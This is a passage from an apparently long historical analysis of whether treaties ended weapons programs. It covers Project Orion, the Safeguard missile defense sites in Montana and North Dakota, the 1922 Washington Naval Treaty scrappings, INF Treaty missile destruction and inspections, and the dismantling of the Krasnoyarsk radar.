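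It is also not clear that the treaty has kept Orion from coming back. In a foreword written in 2012, which Bernstein published, Dyson said that the political and environmental objections of 1965 were probably permanent, but he added another reason that would apply even if the bombs produced no fallout. Cameras, computers and radios had improved so much that a few robot craft with payloads of about a ton could do the survey for which Orion had needed a thousand tons. He wrote that even if an Orion ship appeared by magic, nobody would have a suitable mission for it.

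The treaty was probably not necessary for Orion's termination in 1965. The Pentagon would not let the project grow, the Air Force would not keep it without a partner, and NASA had refused to be that partner both before and after the ban. The treaty was not sufficient either, because the research was still legal and the government kept funding it for more than a year after the ban. The treaty contributed to the termination, but less than the funding decisions of the Pentagon and NASA. The ban was enough by itself to keep an Orion from flying for as long as the United States chose to leave it unamended. Even without the ban, none would have flown, because nobody had agreed to pay for a ship.

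## Safeguard and the limit on missile defenses

The Army built and operated Safeguard, whereas Orion was never built. The test ban forbade Orion's flights, but the ABM Treaty allowed Safeguard's North Dakota site, which is the one people usually mean when they say the treaty closed Safeguard. The treaty did forbid a site in Montana, and the US government ordered a halt there on the day of the signing. The claim that the treaty ended Safeguard therefore covers two terminations almost four years apart, and the evidence that the treaty was the cause is much stronger for Montana than for North Dakota.

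### Two radars and a hundred interceptors

Safeguard's main task was to protect 150 Air Force Minuteman missiles in underground silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The Soviet Union would have less reason to strike first if enough of these missiles were likely to survive and strike back.

*Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Baucom, 1989), an official history, describes how a battle would have gone. The first of two radars, the Perimeter Acquisition Radar, faced north and could detect warheads 1,800 miles away, at about the time they passed over the pole. That left six minutes to plan the defense. Computers worked out where each warhead was heading and passed the data to the Missile Site Radar, a concrete pyramid with its top cut off, near the village of Nekoma. This radar could find targets up to 300 miles away in any direction, and guided the interceptors.

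The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so they only had to get close to their targets. The 30 Spartans, each 55 feet long, would meet an attack above the atmosphere, where their X-rays could destroy a warhead several miles away. A real attack would probably include decoys, and in space a light decoy travels just like a warhead. Air resistance slows decoys more than warheads, so the radar could distinguish them once they were deep in the atmosphere. The 70 Sprints would not launch until then, which left each one only seconds to reach its target. A Sprint's electronics could withstand a hundred times the force of gravity, and at top speed its skin was hotter than the inside of its motor.

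The equipment worked in tests over the Pacific, but people doubted whether the Army was building the right system. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1975* (1978) records 54 system tests, 47 of which met their objectives.

In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a thin defense of the whole country against the few simple missiles that China was expected to have. Ten of its fifteen areas were major cities, and many residents did not want nuclear interceptors nearby. Critics called the bases "megaton magnets". The Nixon administration halted Sentinel in February 1969 and replaced it in March with Safeguard, which used nearly the same equipment but would defend missile fields first. It was planned for up to twelve sites, beginning with Grand Forks and with Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*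 (Spinardi, 2010), a study of documents in Nixon's archives, describes Safeguard as a compromise between officials who wanted to protect missiles from the Soviet Union and officials who wanted to protect people from China.

The compromise left each Safeguard site with a weak point, its single Missile Site Radar, a large radar useful for watching a wide area. The Army had asked for two per site and been refused. An attacker could hit that radar first with small warheads, leaving the remaining interceptors without guidance, and then destroy the silos with large warheads. A defense designed for silos from the start would have used smaller, cheaper radars and only Sprint-type missiles. The Army was developing such a system, called Site Defense, before Safeguard was finished.

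People inside the program knew about these problems years before the treaty. In January 1970 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, prepared a memorandum for Nixon citing an Army analysis that the first two sites would save only about 20 Minuteman missiles in an all-out Soviet attack. That April, Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the administration that Safeguard would meet its specifications but that its military contribution would be "very slight". Bell also wanted to leave the missile defense business.

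### A treaty fitted to existing sites

In April 1970, American negotiators offered to limit each side to defending its capital, which would have banned the North Dakota site. The Soviet side promptly accepted. Moscow already had such a system, which the Americans called Galosh. Washington had none, and the Senate refused to pay for one, so the treaty would have left the United States with no missile defense. The Nixon administration spent the next year trying to back out of the offer. It proposed a complete ban as an alternative, then a limit of four American sites at missile fields and one Soviet site at Moscow, then three American sites and one Soviet. The final treaty allowed each side one site at its capital and one at a missile field.

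The ABM Treaty's details match what already existed. Each permitted area could have up to 100 interceptors within a radius of 150 kilometers. A missile-field site could also have 18 smaller radars and two large ones comparable to those operating or under construction on the day of signing, which fit the pair in North Dakota. A capital could have six radar complexes, each no more than three kilometers across, which fit the existing system around Moscow. A U.S. Army historical article concludes that in many respects the treaty "validated the status quo".

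A companion agreement signed the same day froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

### The Montana site

On 26 May 1972, the day Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird ordered the Army to stop construction at Malmstrom and every other site except North Dakota, which was about 80 percent complete. He did this without waiting for the Senate to approve the treaty. Work stopped the next day. The newspaper in Conrad, Montana, reported thousands of workers with nowhere to go and lines of parked railroad cars loaded with steel. By the end of the year, the Army had shut down the command in charge of the Malmstrom site. Two years after the signing, the Corps of Engineers said it had finished restoring the land for farming.

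If the treaty had not been signed that Friday, work in Montana would almost certainly have continued. Congress had paid for the site, and the crews were there. Spinardi mentions no plan to cancel it. The order to stop work came on the day of the signing and covered what the treaty prohibited.

The best objection is that weak support at home led to both the treaty and the loss of the site. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, whom Spinardi quotes, thought the fight in Congress had made Nixon more willing to trade away missile defenses. That may explain why Nixon signed, but weak support had not stopped construction in the three years since Congress approved the site. Some senators had voted for Safeguard to give Nixon a bargaining chip, and if the talks had failed, they would have had a new reason to keep funding it.

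The treaty therefore ended work in Montana that would otherwise have continued for at least the next few years. Whether the site would have lasted longer is harder to say. According to the enthusiasts' website nuclearabms.info, Montana was about 19 months behind Grand Forks. On that schedule, it would have begun operating in late 1976 and reached full strength in the spring of 1977, when it would have faced the same objections that had already closed Grand Forks.

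The treaty's effect on the rest of the twelve-site plan was smaller. By 1971 Congress had approved sites at two more missile fields, in Missouri and Wyoming, which the treaty also ruled out. Congress had stopped the other eight, which were mainly for protecting the population, on its own. Burr (2000), in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*, a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, writes that by 1970 Congress would fund only a few sites to defend Minuteman.

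### How the North Dakota site closed

The Pentagon was planning to scale down the North Dakota site before it was finished. In the summer of 1973, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Army to plan on reducing the site's operations in fiscal year 1977, according to Lang (2017) in *SMDC History*, a series by the Army's missile defense command. In February 1974, Schlesinger told Congress that Safeguard would run at full capacity for only a year. Baucom writes that in the autumn of 1975 the House discovered that the Defense Department had been planning for two years to deactivate the site on 1 July 1976.

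These accounts are more consistent than they first appear. Schlesinger gave his order in 1973, two years before the autumn of 1975. The government's fiscal year then began on 1 July, so planners in 1973 would have expected fiscal 1977 to start on 1 July 1976. The accounts do disagree about what would have remained after that date. Lang writes of reduced operations, Schlesinger spoke of less than full-time ones, Baucom writes that the site would be deactivated, and Burr writes that the Army had decided to make it "non-operational". Lang adds that the Army looked at several options for limited operations, so the Pentagon had probably decided when full operation would end but not what would follow.

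The site began operating on 1 April 1975 with 28 Sprints and 8 Spartans, according to the Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site's *50 Years Later* (2025). Crews installed the last of the hundred interceptors in mid-September. Lang and Spinardi date full operation to 28 September, while Baucom and the U.S. Army Center of Military History, in its summary for fiscal 1976, date it to 1 October. Lang adds that the Army was three days ahead of schedule, which probably explains the difference, since 1 October was the date the Army had set four years earlier.

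By then the House Appropriations Committee had recommended closing the site. Lang dates the recommendation to the day the site became fully operational, but the committee's printed report is dated 25 September. The report's title page is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *2/9/76 HR9861 Department of Defense Appropriation Act 1976 (2)* (1976). On 2 October the full House voted to close the site.

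Safeguard could fire at incoming missiles for 315 days, including about 19 weeks with all 100 interceptors. The popular story that it ran for only one day counts from its official opening on 1 October to the House vote on 2 October, but that vote in one chamber did not close the site.

Schlesinger wrote to the Senate the day after the House vote, asking it to keep the site running. He argued that the Army would learn from operating a complicated system, that the northern radar was useful for early warning, and that the United States should not give up its missile defense without seeking some Soviet concession in return. The Senate Appropriations Committee agreed. It thought the small cost of running the site for a while made sense when almost $6 billion had already been spent.

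On 14 November the full Senate narrowly rejected a proposal to close the site from Senator Edward Kennedy, a leading opponent of the system since 1969. Four days later he offered a compromise that kept the Perimeter Acquisition Radar and closed everything else, and it passed by 52 votes to 47. Baucom writes that the Pentagon's own plan to deactivate the site then undermined attempts to reverse the decision. On 12 December the House approved the conference report, the version of the defense bill negotiated by the two chambers, by 314 to 57, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The Senate then amended the bill again, and President Gerald Ford signed it on 9 February 1976. At 2:58 the next afternoon, operators shut down the computers that ran the Missile Site Radar, according to *MSR Deactivation*, a web page that collects memories of the site. The Army removed the missiles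 by the end of the fiscal year and adapted the Perimeter Acquisition Radar to give better warning of attacks.

Burr describes this as the first time Congress had independently terminated a nuclear weapons program, and says the Ford administration wanted to keep the site. "Independently" is too strong, because the Pentagon had planned to end full operation on 1 July and Congress brought that date forward by less than five months. The administration's resistance also seems to have faded. In his signing statement, kept in the White House file on the bill at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Ford objected to a ban on aid to Angola and to a clause about ammunition plants, but did not mention Safeguard.

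Sources also give very different costs, mostly because they count different things. Baucom puts appropriations for the whole Safeguard program at $5.8 billion through fiscal 1974, and *MSR Deactivation* gives $5.7 billion since 1969. The North Dakota complex accounted for about $906 million of this. The Army spent about $10 billion on missile defense from fiscal 1956 on, including earlier systems. Conversions to recent dollars are less reliable. Spinardi gives over $30 billion in 2010 dollars and *MSR Deactivation* gives $32 billion in 2024 dollars, but American prices rose by more than 40 percent between those years, so the two figures can't both be conversions of the same sum in the same year's dollars.

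In 1969 opponents of Safeguard feared that it would be hard to stop once deployment began. Adam Yarmolinsky, one of them, warned that a production line for interceptors would create powerful pressure to expand the system. Local people had a lot to lose. The Historic American Engineering Record's *Phase-Out / Abandonment of the SRMSC* quotes an estimate that 1,500 people in Langdon, about a third of its population, had jobs connected with the site, and reports that school enrollment fell by about half after it closed. But the organizations that usually defend a program had little interest in defending this one. Bell Laboratories wanted to get out, and the Army's missile defense agency preferred Site Defense.

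### Why one site was not enough

The House committee argued that Soviet MIRVs had "essentially nullified" Safeguard. A MIRV is a missile carrying several warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. Studies that the Defense Department gave the committee in September 1975 concluded that such missiles could overwhelm the site. The committee also worried that the radars were exposed.

Simple arithmetic supports the committee. If each attacking missile carries eight warheads, roughly the load of the largest new Soviet missile, the SS-18, then 100 perfect interceptors could stop the 96 warheads on twelve missiles. A thirteenth missile would raise the total to 104, and at least four warheads would get through. If the defenders fire two interceptors at each warhead in case one misses, they can engage only 50 warheads, so seven missiles carrying 56 would be enough to get some through.

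The same calculation can separate the effect of the treaty from that of MIRVs. In the table, every interceptor is assumed to work and destroy one warhead.

| Defense | Interceptors | Single-warhead missiles needed to exceed it | Eight-warhead missiles needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota alone, 1974 limit | 100 | 101 | 13 |
| Two sites, 1972 limit | 200 | 201 | 26 |
| Four missile fields, as planned in 1969 | 384 | 385 | 49 |
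| All twelve sites, as planned | about 900 | about 900 | about 113 |

Without either the treaty or MIRVs, the Soviet Union would have needed about 900 missiles to exhaust the full system's interceptors. The treaty's limit alone would have cut this to 101, and MIRVs alone to about 113. Together they cut it to 13, less than 1 percent of the Soviet launchers allowed in 1972. On paper, the treaty weakened the defense about as much as MIRVs did.

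This comparison overstates the treaty's importance, because Congress was never going to pay for all twelve sites. Without the treaty, the United States would more likely have had two to four. An attacker would then have needed roughly 26 to 49 missiles instead of 13, still a small part of the Soviet force. Larger systems would also have been weaker than the table indicates, since an attacker could concentrate on one site at a time.

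A missile defense can be useful even if it runs out of interceptors. To aim two warheads at each of 150 silos, the Soviet Union would have needed 300 warheads, or 38 eight-warhead missiles. The defenders could have ignored the warheads aimed at 100 of the silos and spent their interceptors on the other 50. If everything worked, this would have saved 50 Minuteman missiles. But the one Missile Site Radar had to survive, and the attacker would have aimed at it first. The Army estimated that even two sites would save only about 20 missiles.

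The treaty also blocked the Army's plan for countering MIRVs. Site Defense was to be built in modules, each with three small radars and about 100 improved Sprints, with more modules added as the Soviet threat grew. The 1974 limit allowed only one module's worth of interceptors in the whole country. According to the Historic American Engineering Record, critics doubted that a single Safeguard site was effective, and the treaty left no way to strengthen it. Spinardi similarly concludes that even committed supporters found the expense hard to justify once the treaty meant that Grand Forks would always be the only site.

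### Opposition before the treaty

Bob Gamboa, an engineer who was at the site until the power went off, recalled that the project ended "due to the SALT talks with the Russians", the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced the ABM Treaty. Many people have since repeated this explanation. The historian James Cameron argues nearly the reverse in *The Double Game*, which draws on declassified records of presidents' conversations with their advisers. According to the publisher's summary on Booktopia, public and congressional support for missile defense fell so sharply in 1969 that Nixon had to give up the system through agreements with Moscow, against his own convictions. If Cameron is right, the treaty was partly a result of Safeguard's political weakness.

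The Senate record supports him up to a point. In March 1969 one of Nixon's advisers estimated that the modified plan would lose 58 to 42. Nixon himself lobbied for months, and the decisive vote on 6 August was a 50–50 tie, which Vice President Spiro Agnew broke in the administration's favor. Only a few years earlier, Congress had been voting more money for missile defense than the Pentagon wanted to spend.

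But the tied vote did not reject Safeguard, and some of the opposition was milder than the tie suggests. Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 53* records that on the same day, the Senate voted 89 to 11 against barring all money for Safeguard, including research. The next day it voted 70 to 27 against a proposal to continue research but buy no operational missiles. According to Spinardi, congressional opposition to Safeguard in those years peaked in August 1969, and its supporters won other votes more easily. Congress kept funding the North Dakota site for six more years.

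The negotiations may even have kept the site going. Baucom thinks Safeguard survived in Congress mainly as a bargaining chip to trade for limits on Soviet missiles. Nixon told the scientist Jerome Wiesner that he needed it for this purpose. Spinardi doubts that this was Nixon's only aim, because Nixon kept pushing for population defense after it had become a liability in Congress, and because Kissinger had advised him in May 1969 that a complete ban was probably not in America's interest. But Nixon's aims matter less for explaining the votes in Congress than what senators believed they were funding. If some of them voted yes only to strengthen the negotiators, Safeguard might have ended earlier without the talks. Their support would also have weakened once the treaty was signed, because Safeguard was no longer needed as a bargaining chip.

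The planned defense of Washington is a much simpler case. The treaty allowed it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Nixon administration wanted it. On the day Laird stopped work in Montana, he told the Army to study how to build it "on the fastest reasonable schedule". But Congress had refused to support a Washington site before the treaty and refused again afterward. Lang writes that the administration "quietly dropped" the idea in the face of congressional and popular opposition. The 1974 protocol then took away each country's right to a second site. Congress had already declined to build the site the United States gave up, so the protocol did not end an American program.

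The closure of the North Dakota site falls somewhere between these cases. Opposition in Congress was older than the treaty but had not been strong enough to win. It won in November 1975 by five votes. A switch by three senators would have reversed the result, so almost any argument that moved a few people could have been decisive, and the argument that one permitted site could not cope with MIRVs was central to the debate. The treaty may also have helped by limiting Soviet defenses, because senators could vote to close the American site without fearing that the Soviet Union would build a nationwide defense. A critic of the closure complained at the time that Congress was relying on a "fuzzy hope" of Soviet restraint.

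### The Moscow system

The Soviet Union had the same limit of one site and 100 interceptors, yet it kept its defense of Moscow and later upgraded it. Moscow's system was no better able to survive a large attack. The Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site describes it as far less advanced than Safeguard, and the United States would probably have attacked it with Minuteman III missiles, which carried multiple warheads and devices to confuse defenses. If the treaty's limit alone had made a site not worth keeping, the Soviet Union should have closed its site too.

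The same limit of 100 interceptors could have mattered more in North Dakota than in Moscow, because the North Dakota site defended missile silos rather than a capital. A country might want to defend its capital against a few missiles, launched by accident or by a small nuclear power, and 100 interceptors could be plenty for that. An attack on 150 silos makes sense only if it is large enough to destroy most of them, so a silo defense has little purpose unless it works against a large attack. The North Dakota site could offer the central United States some protection against a small attack, but this was a side benefit. The Minuteman missiles near Grand Forks were also only about a seventh of American land-based missiles, and the United States had submarines and bombers as well, whereas the Soviet Union had only one capital.

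The two governments also made their decisions differently. The House and the Senate voted on the American site in public, and opponents could cite testimony from former presidential science advisers and the Pentagon's own studies. The Soviet leadership faced nothing like this. The best evidence that politics mattered is that the United States chose not to build its own version of the Moscow system. The 1972 treaty allowed it to, and after 1974 it could still have chosen to defend its capital instead of its missile field.

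The Moscow system therefore rules out the simplest version of the claim, that the limit of 100 interceptors forced Safeguard to close. The limit may still have contributed, because the Soviet Union had a use for a small defense and the United States mostly did not.

Without the treaty, the North Dakota site would probably have stayed open past February 1976. It would have been one of at least two sites, the Army could have added interceptors, and the Senate would not have had the reassurance of a limit on Soviet defenses. But the site's radar would have been just as fragile, it would have faced the same Soviet MIRVs, and the Army was already working on its replacement, so it probably would not have lasted many more years in its original form. The treaty contributed to the closure and probably brought it forward, but Congress and the Pentagon made the decision. The treaty had a more lasting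 effect on later systems, because the United States could not lawfully replace Safeguard with anything larger while the treaty was in force.

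## Treaties that required weapons to be destroyed

The ABM Treaty had its clearest effect in Montana, where the United States had to tear down a missile defense site it had begun to build. Two other treaties also required weapons to be destroyed, one covering the battle fleets of five naval powers and the other a whole class of nuclear missiles. When a treaty requires the parties to destroy particular weapons by a particular date, there is little doubt afterward about whether the program ended. It can still be unclear whether the owner would have kept the weapons without the treaty, because negotiators can choose ships and missiles that were already being phased out.

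### The battleships of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began competing to build capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that carried the heaviest guns. On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened a conference in Washington by telling the delegates which ships each navy should give up. His plan, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), called for the United States to give up ships on which it had already spent more than $330 million.

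| Navy | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage given up | Ships kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15, all under construction | 15 | 845,740 | 18 |
| Britain | 4, none begun | 19 | 583,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7, of which 2 not begun | 10 | 448,928 | 10 |

Japan was also to abandon eight ships that existed only as plans. The Spectator (1921) put the number of ships to be scrapped at 66, which matches the table's total if Britain's four are left out.

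At the conference, Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, one of its newest battleships. In return, the United States could finish two more ships if it scrapped two older ones, and Britain could build two new ships if it scrapped four. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, set long-term limits of 525,000 tons of capital ships each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions, none could be started until November 1931.

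The treaty's scrapping rules, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States, left little room for interpretation. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, each navy had to make the condemned ships useless for war by removing their guns, ammunition, range-finders, radio and either side armor or engines. Within 18 months, it had to sink the ships, break them up or turn them into targets. Each country could keep only one target ship at a time.

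The battleship *Washington* shows how quickly the treaty took effect. *Washington (Battleship No. 47)* (Cressman, 2016) records that shipbuilders in Camden, New Jersey, launched it in September 1921 and stopped work on 8 February 1922, two days after the signing, when it was 75.9 percent complete. A press dispatch of December 1921, *Smaller Navies*, had named it as one of the two ships the United States would be allowed to finish, but the final treaty specified only two ships of its class, and the Navy completed the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*. The Navy sank the *Washington* in gunnery practice on 25 November 1924, about three months before the treaty's deadline.

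The Navy had stopped building the ship a year and a half before the Washington Naval Treaty became binding in August 1923, much as the Army stopped work on its missile defense site in Montana on the day Nixon signed the ABM Treaty. But the Navy did not destroy the hull until every government had ratified, so the United States could still have finished the ship if one of them had backed out.

### What the budgets of 1921 would have ended

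All three governments were short of money, which gave them a reason to cancel ships with or without a treaty. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, by the historian John Maurer in The National Interest, reports that Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921 and Japan's by more than 8 percent, and that the Japanese navy's budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915, to almost a third of government spending. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had won approval for the new ships, complained that "we cannot proceed at the current pace".

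The United States could best afford to continue building, but Congress was growing reluctant to fund the program and was slowing it without ending it. In February 1921 the House Naval Committee recommended $90 million for construction, $248 million less than the Navy had requested, according to the Waikato Times' *America's Navy* (1921). Later that month, the House rejected an amendment that would have withheld the money until the president called a disarmament conference, then passed a bill to continue the program, according to the Star (Christchurch)'s *American Navy* (1921).

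The treaty deserves more credit for scrapping some ships than others. Most of the older ones would soon have been scrapped anyway. Hughes noted in his proposal that Britain had already scrapped some of the 19 older ships on its list, so the famous total of 66 includes ships that no longer existed. The ships not yet begun were also unlikely to be built, especially in Britain, where Prime Minister David Lloyd George thought the age of the battleship was over.

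The case that the Washington Naval Treaty caused ships to be scrapped is strongest for those still under construction. The battleship *Washington* was three-quarters complete, and even a stingy Congress would probably have paid to finish it. Some of the American battle cruisers and larger battleships were much less advanced. At $90 million a year, Congress might have finished a few of them late and dropped the others.

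These guesses treat each country separately, but the governments were reacting to one another. British ministers feared falling behind the American program, and Japan had planned its new fleet to counter it. A month before the conference, President Harding told a friendly journalist that if the other powers refused to agree, the United States would race them. Maurer's account in The National Interest suggests Harding expected that a refusal would help him get the money from Congress. Without an agreement, the United States, which had the most money, would have had a new argument for building, and Britain and Japan would have found it harder to stop. Budget limits alone would probably have ended part of each program, over several years and at different speeds. The treaty ended all three at the same time, including ships that at least one government would otherwise have finished.

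The agreement on Pacific bases is less impressive because it mostly banned fortifications the United States was not going to build. Japan had wanted a fleet 70 percent as strong as the American one. Katō accepted 60 percent after Britain and the United States agreed not to strengthen their fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Hughes conceded this easily because he believed Congress would never pay to fortify Guam and the Philippines in peacetime.

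### Two sides' missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a truck-mounted missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach any country in Western Europe. In 1979, NATO responded by planning to station 572 American missiles in Europe starting in 1983, while offering to negotiate. The INF Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, nuclear or not, along with their launchers and support equipment.

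Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the total destroyed at 2,692 missiles.

| Side | Missile type | Number destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Pershing II | 234 |
| United States | Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 |
| United States | Pershing IA | 169 |
| Soviet Union | SS-20 | 654 |
| Soviet Union | SS-4 | 149 |
| Soviet Union | SS-5 | 6 |
| Soviet Union | SS-12 | 718 |
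| Soviet Union | SS-23 | 239 |
| Soviet Union | SSC-X-4 cruise missile | 80 |

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet government had reason to accept this imbalance because its own missiles in this class could not hit most of the United States, while a Pershing II launched from West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes.

Both sides had tried to keep some of their intermediate-range missiles. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the Soviet Union agreed to remove these missiles from Europe but wanted to keep 100 warheads in Asia, and the United States would have kept 100 on its own territory. The Soviet government also refused to sign a separate treaty on these missiles unless the United States accepted limits on missile defense research, a condition it dropped in February 1987. It had also wanted the treaty to include British and French missiles,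 but gave that up. Some American officials wanted the right to convert Pershing IIs into a shorter-range missile instead of destroying them.

The SS-23 is good evidence that the treaty took away weapons their owners wanted to keep. It was a new missile, and the Soviet General Staff said its range was about 400 kilometers, below the treaty's lower limit. Gorbachev agreed to include it anyway, and senior officers resented the decision for years.

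Other entries in the table are weaker evidence. The SS-20 had been replacing the SS-4 and SS-5, which dated from around 1960, and the US Army had already replaced its Pershing IAs with Pershing IIs. The SS-4, SS-5 and Pershing IA together account for 324 missiles, or 12 percent of the total. The other 2,368 belonged to types that at least one side was still using or preparing to deploy, and the United States was still sending cruise missiles to Europe when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty.

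Judged over the three years it allowed for destroying the missiles, the INF Treaty ended both programs by the counterfactual test. Its effect over a longer period is less certain, because the Cold War was ending. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its shorter-range ground-launched nuclear weapons, which no treaty covered, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts about a week later. If the INF missiles had still been in Europe that autumn, the two governments might have destroyed many of them too. But nobody could have counted on this in 1987, and the treaty may have helped improve the relations that made the later cuts possible.

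### How inspectors checked the missiles

Satellites can count missile silos, but many INF missiles traveled by truck and could be hidden in sheds, so the treaty needed inspectors. The Pentagon set up a new inspection agency with a staff of about 40, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles and launchers, with the location of each base, depot and factory involved. The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. In July and August, inspectors visited the listed sites and compared what they found with the lists, which gave both sides a starting count from which to subtract destroyed weapons.

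Each side then moved its missiles to a few designated sites to destroy them. Each had 90 days to move deployed shorter-range missiles there, according to the treaty provisions printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987). Inspectors from the other side watched crews burn, crush, cut up or explode the missiles. The shorter-range missiles had to be destroyed within 18 months and the rest within three years. After the last missile left a base, inspectors could return to confirm that the base had closed.

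Inspectors could also visit current and former missile sites at short notice. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) reproduces the inspection protocol, which set the rules for these visits. A team of up to ten people gave at least 16 hours' notice that it was coming, but named the site only after landing. The host country then had an hour to stop certain vehicles and equipment from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the team there. The inspectors could look around for 24 hours, with an extension of up to eight. A government hiding a few missiles at the site would have had to move them within the first hour without satellites noticing. However, the inspectors could not check undeclared sites for missiles.

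The remaining risk was that a factory would make new missiles. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, which had assembled SS-20s. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Both teams watched the gates around the clock and could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Votkinsk was hard to monitor because it still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and one of its stages looked like a stage of the SS-20 from the outside. The Americans could measure the containers leaving the plant and have up to eight of them opened each year.

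The inspections continued for ten years after the last missile was destroyed. They ended on 31 May 2001, according to a U.S. State Department *Fact Sheet* (2001), but the ban lasted until 2019.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The INF Treaty listed the missiles to be destroyed, set deadlines and provided for inspectors. The Soviet Union demolished the Krasnoyarsk radar without any such provisions, because of one sentence in the ABM Treaty and years of American complaints.

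The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country might also guide interceptors, and because such radars take years to build, they would be the slowest part of a nationwide missile defense to complete. If neither side built them, each would have plenty of warning before the other could field such a defense. In 1983 American intelligence discovered that the Soviet Union was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, hundreds of miles from the nearest border. It faced northeast across thousands of miles of Soviet territory.

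The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. But Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms issues for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because of the direction it faced. Katayev (1986) also noted that the Americans were disputing the space-tracking explanation.

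A CIA report from June 1986, described by the National Security Archive, concluded that the radar was meant to close the last gap in Soviet early warning, although the American government suspected, or at least suggested, that it was part of a missile defense. The builders had put it in the wrong place to save money and to be near transport. The radar was still illegal, but it wasn't the start of a nationwide defense.

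The Soviet Union spent several years trying to get something in return for the radar. One internal paper, also published by the National Security Archive, proposed that the United States drop the matter in exchange for Soviet silence about American radars. As a last resort, the paper proposed dismantling the equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. That promise would have obstructed President Reagan's plans for new missile defenses. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later offered to dismantle the radar in return for such a promise, but said he would rather turn it into an international space center.

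The United States refused these offers. At a meeting in Geneva in 1988, American officials said that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that they also threatened to call the radar a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds for abandoning the treaty. The Soviet Union stopped construction in October 1988.

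In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that the Soviet Union would take the radar down without conditions. Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation on 23 October. Dismantling began in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

Some of this can be attributed to Gorbachev, though probably not all. The legal argument had been just as good in 1983, but earlier Soviet leaders had not acted on it. Gorbachev wanted a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, and the radar stood in the way (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). He was also trying to convince foreign governments that the Soviet Union had become more honest. Shevardnadze presented the admission as an example of acknowledging and correcting mistakes.

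But a reforming government does not normally demolish a 30-story radar that it has nearly built and still has a use for. Without the ABM Treaty, the radar would have been legal and the United States would have had no particular reason to demand its removal. The Soviet papers show no sign that anyone wanted to cancel it for lack of money. The State Department recorded a Soviet contact telling American officials that Moscow wanted to use the station if possible because it had cost so much. After the decision, some people complained that the government was forgetting Soviet interests. Shevardnadze replied that giving up the station saved the ABM Treaty and cleared the way for the next agreement (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

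The treaty and the change in Soviet politics were therefore both necessary. A comparison with American radars supports this. When the Soviet Union complained that the United States was violating the same treaty by modernizing its early-warning stations in Greenland and England, the United States finished both anyway. The legal case was weaker, because the American stations replaced older ones on the same sites, but the United States also had less to lose by ignoring the complaint.

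### Why these weapons were easy to list and count

A battleship takes years to build and cannot be hidden in a harbor. The Washington treaty had no inspectors and only required countries to report the size and dates of new ships, but this was enough for the ships that had to be scrapped. The Krasnoyarsk radar was also hard to hide, because it was visible from space. INF missiles were much easier to hide, so the INF treaty needed inspectors at factory gates. But the missiles were still solid objects with known dimensions, and only a few factories could make them.

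The two disarmament treaties also specified which weapons had to be destroyed, in different ways. Hughes's proposal named ships to scrap, but the final text of the Washington Naval Treaty named the ships each navy could keep and required the three largest navies to dispose of all their other capital ships, including those under construction, so a government could not save a ship by leaving it off the list. The INF Treaty named the existing missile types and banned any future missile in the same range, so a new model with a new name would also have been illegal.

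Deadlines mattered because they made delay a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their 2,692 missiles in three years. The ABM Treaty set no deadline for correcting violations, and the Soviet Union didn't start dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar until almost seven years after it was discovered. For much of that time, the Soviet Union could keep building the radar while diplomats argued.

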